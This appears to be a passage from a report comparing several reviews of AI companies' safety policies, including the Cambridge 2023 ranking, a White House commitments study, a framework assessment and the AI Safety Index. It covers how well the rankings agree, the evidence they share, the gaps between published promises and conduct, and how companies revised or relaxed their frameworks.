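The Cambridge team ranked one company above the other in 14 of the 15 possible pairs; Google DeepMind and Microsoft tied. The White House study ranks 10 of those 14 pairs the same way, ties one and reverses three, all involving OpenAI. The framework assessment ranks eight the same way and reverses five. The first AI Safety Index put the four companies it also covered in the Cambridge order, but OpenAI has ranked above Google DeepMind in every edition since.

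OpenAI ranked low in 2023 partly because it had not yet finished its scaling policy. The White House study left out capability scaling, which was OpenAI's main weakness.

Soares had ranked OpenAI second after a quick reading, and his order fits the later reviews better than the Cambridge scores do. Compared with his order, one pair of companies is reversed in the White House study, three in the framework assessment and none in the 2026 index. He gave OpenAI credit for taking the most serious risks seriously, which may have predicted its later policies better than the gaps in its 2023 document did. But his order fits better only because of where he placed OpenAI, which the Cambridge team had put just one point behind second place.

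Meta came last in 2023, but its framework later scored slightly higher than those of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon. Stelling and colleagues explained that Meta made more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind used more discretionary wording. They scored only the frameworks, so Meta's thin model card for Llama 4 did not lower its score. In the broader AI Safety Index, Meta remained well behind the other three.

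The Cambridge team's comments on security also matched the later findings fairly well. The team had praised Amazon's physical security and called Microsoft's controls excellent, while Meta had lost many of its points in that area. In the framework assessment, Amazon scored 74% for the security measures it described, Microsoft 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, and Meta 10%. The comments were a better guide to these security scores than the companies' overall ranks were.

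### How much the agreement proves

Six companies are too few for a firm test. About 7% of the 720 possible rankings without ties would reverse three or fewer pairs of companies from any given ranking, and nearly a quarter would reverse five or fewer. The agreement with the White House study is therefore suggestive, but the agreement with the framework assessment could easily be chance.

Many of the gaps between companies' scores are small. In the White House study, one indicator separates OpenAI from Anthropic, Anthropic from Google, and Google from Microsoft. Meta and Amazon are two indicators behind Microsoft. The researchers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of their scores, so a slightly different reading of the documents could have changed the order.

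The reviews also share evidence and people. Wang and colleagues list the UK responses of Inflection, Meta and Microsoft among their sources, so they partly reassessed documents from 2023. According to the Future of Life Institute, the July 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index took its assessment of safety frameworks directly from SaferAI. In 2026 the panel gave its own grades but still used SaferAI's indicators and evidence. The index also draws on a list of safety research from AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, who was part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's team in 2023.

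Shared values could explain some of the remaining agreement. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, published by Axios, noted that several members of the index's panel are prominent researchers and advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. The White House study is more independent. Its method follows the Stanford transparency index that had put Meta first in 2023, and Rishi Bommasani worked on both. Meta's low position in the study is therefore harder to attribute to a panel focused on catastrophic risk.

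Even independent reviewers would have had to rely mostly on what companies publish, so a company that writes detailed policies will tend to do well year after year, whatever happens inside it. Wang and colleagues gave only Google and Inflection credit for empowering their safety teams, although most of Inflection's staff had left for Microsoft nine months before the study's cut-off date.

### Publishing, promising and doing

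A single score can combine whether a company published a policy, whether the policy commits it to anything, and whether the company did what it said. Google DeepMind's record shows that a company can do much better on one of these than on another.

Google published a great deal, but its safety framework committed it to little. The company wrote the longest response in 2023, released the framework the following year, and earned six of the seven points for public reporting in the White House study. Stelling and colleagues gave the framework 20% overall and noted that it listed the capabilities Google DeepMind tracked but did not promise a system card for each model. Google's 2023 response had not promised one either.

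Less than three months after the White House study's cut-off date, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not publish a model card until 22 days later. Google's good score for past reporting did not predict this delay. Google still received a B for information sharing in the July 2025 AI Safety Index, the same grade as OpenAI.

Google did more on watermarks than it had promised, extending SynthID from images to text, audio and video. A reviewer who graded only how firm Google's promises were would have underestimated this work.

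The AI Safety Index covers companies' conduct more directly than the other reviews because it includes safety benchmarks, lawsuits and investigative journalism, but it averages this evidence with grades for policies. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, acknowledges it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

### Replies from the companies

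Companies have mostly responded to the AI Safety Index by filling in its survey. Of the four companies in the index that had answered the UK government's request, only OpenAI completed the survey in the summer of 2025. Anthropic and Google DeepMind followed that winter, according to the Future of Life Institute, and Meta in 2026. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the growing participation "shows that they care". Taking part also counts towards the information-sharing grade, so a company can improve its score by replying. Meta's grade in that domain rose from D- to D+ in the edition for which it first completed the survey, although the grade also depends on nine other indicators.

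Mistral, the French developer that came last in 2026, told Axios that the institute's index penalises open-weight models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. Meta had similar grounds to complain about its 2023 marks for misuse. But Mistral had also not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul, which it could have done whatever kind of model it released.

Some companies have also published accounts of how they kept their White House commitments, and Wang and colleagues sometimes disagreed with them. Meta, for example, said it had met the information-sharing commitment by releasing material about its models to the public. The researchers counted that as public reporting and gave points for information sharing only when a company went beyond public disclosure. They recommended Anthropic's web page as a model for other companies. It lists each commitment beside the action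 Anthropic took, but the researchers noted that such a page does not prove a company kept its commitments.

### When a weaker promise reflects learning

A company may change its policy because it has learned something. Anthropic and the other developers wrote their first frameworks before anyone had much experience of applying them, and some of the rules worked badly. Anthropic found, for example, that testing every three months led to rushed work. Treating every relaxed rule as a retreat would encourage companies to keep bad rules or to promise less in the first place.

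Other changes are harder to defend as learning. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of dangerous acceleration. The next version referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". If the company had found that doubling was the wrong measure, it could have chosen another number or explained why no number would work. The same revision replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function", which made it harder to tell who was responsible. But Google DeepMind also extended the framework to cover manipulation and the risks of using models internally.

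The clauses that let companies relax their safeguards if competitors do so reflect a different lesson, that being stricter than its rivals puts a company at a disadvantage. Stelling and colleagues acknowledged this argument but warned that when companies measure themselves against one another, one company's lower standard lowers the baseline for the rest. Fortune (2025) reported that Tegmark blamed a lack of regulation for letting competition override safety. On that view, the companies may have understood their situation correctly and still left the public less protected.

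Stelling and colleagues thought outsiders could judge such changes better if companies published a log of revisions and the reasons for them. They cited Anthropic's removal of its pause promise in February 2026 as an example of a well-explained change, because the company set out its reasoning at length. The AI Safety Index panel considered the same change a retreat, and the institute recommended that Anthropic reverse it.
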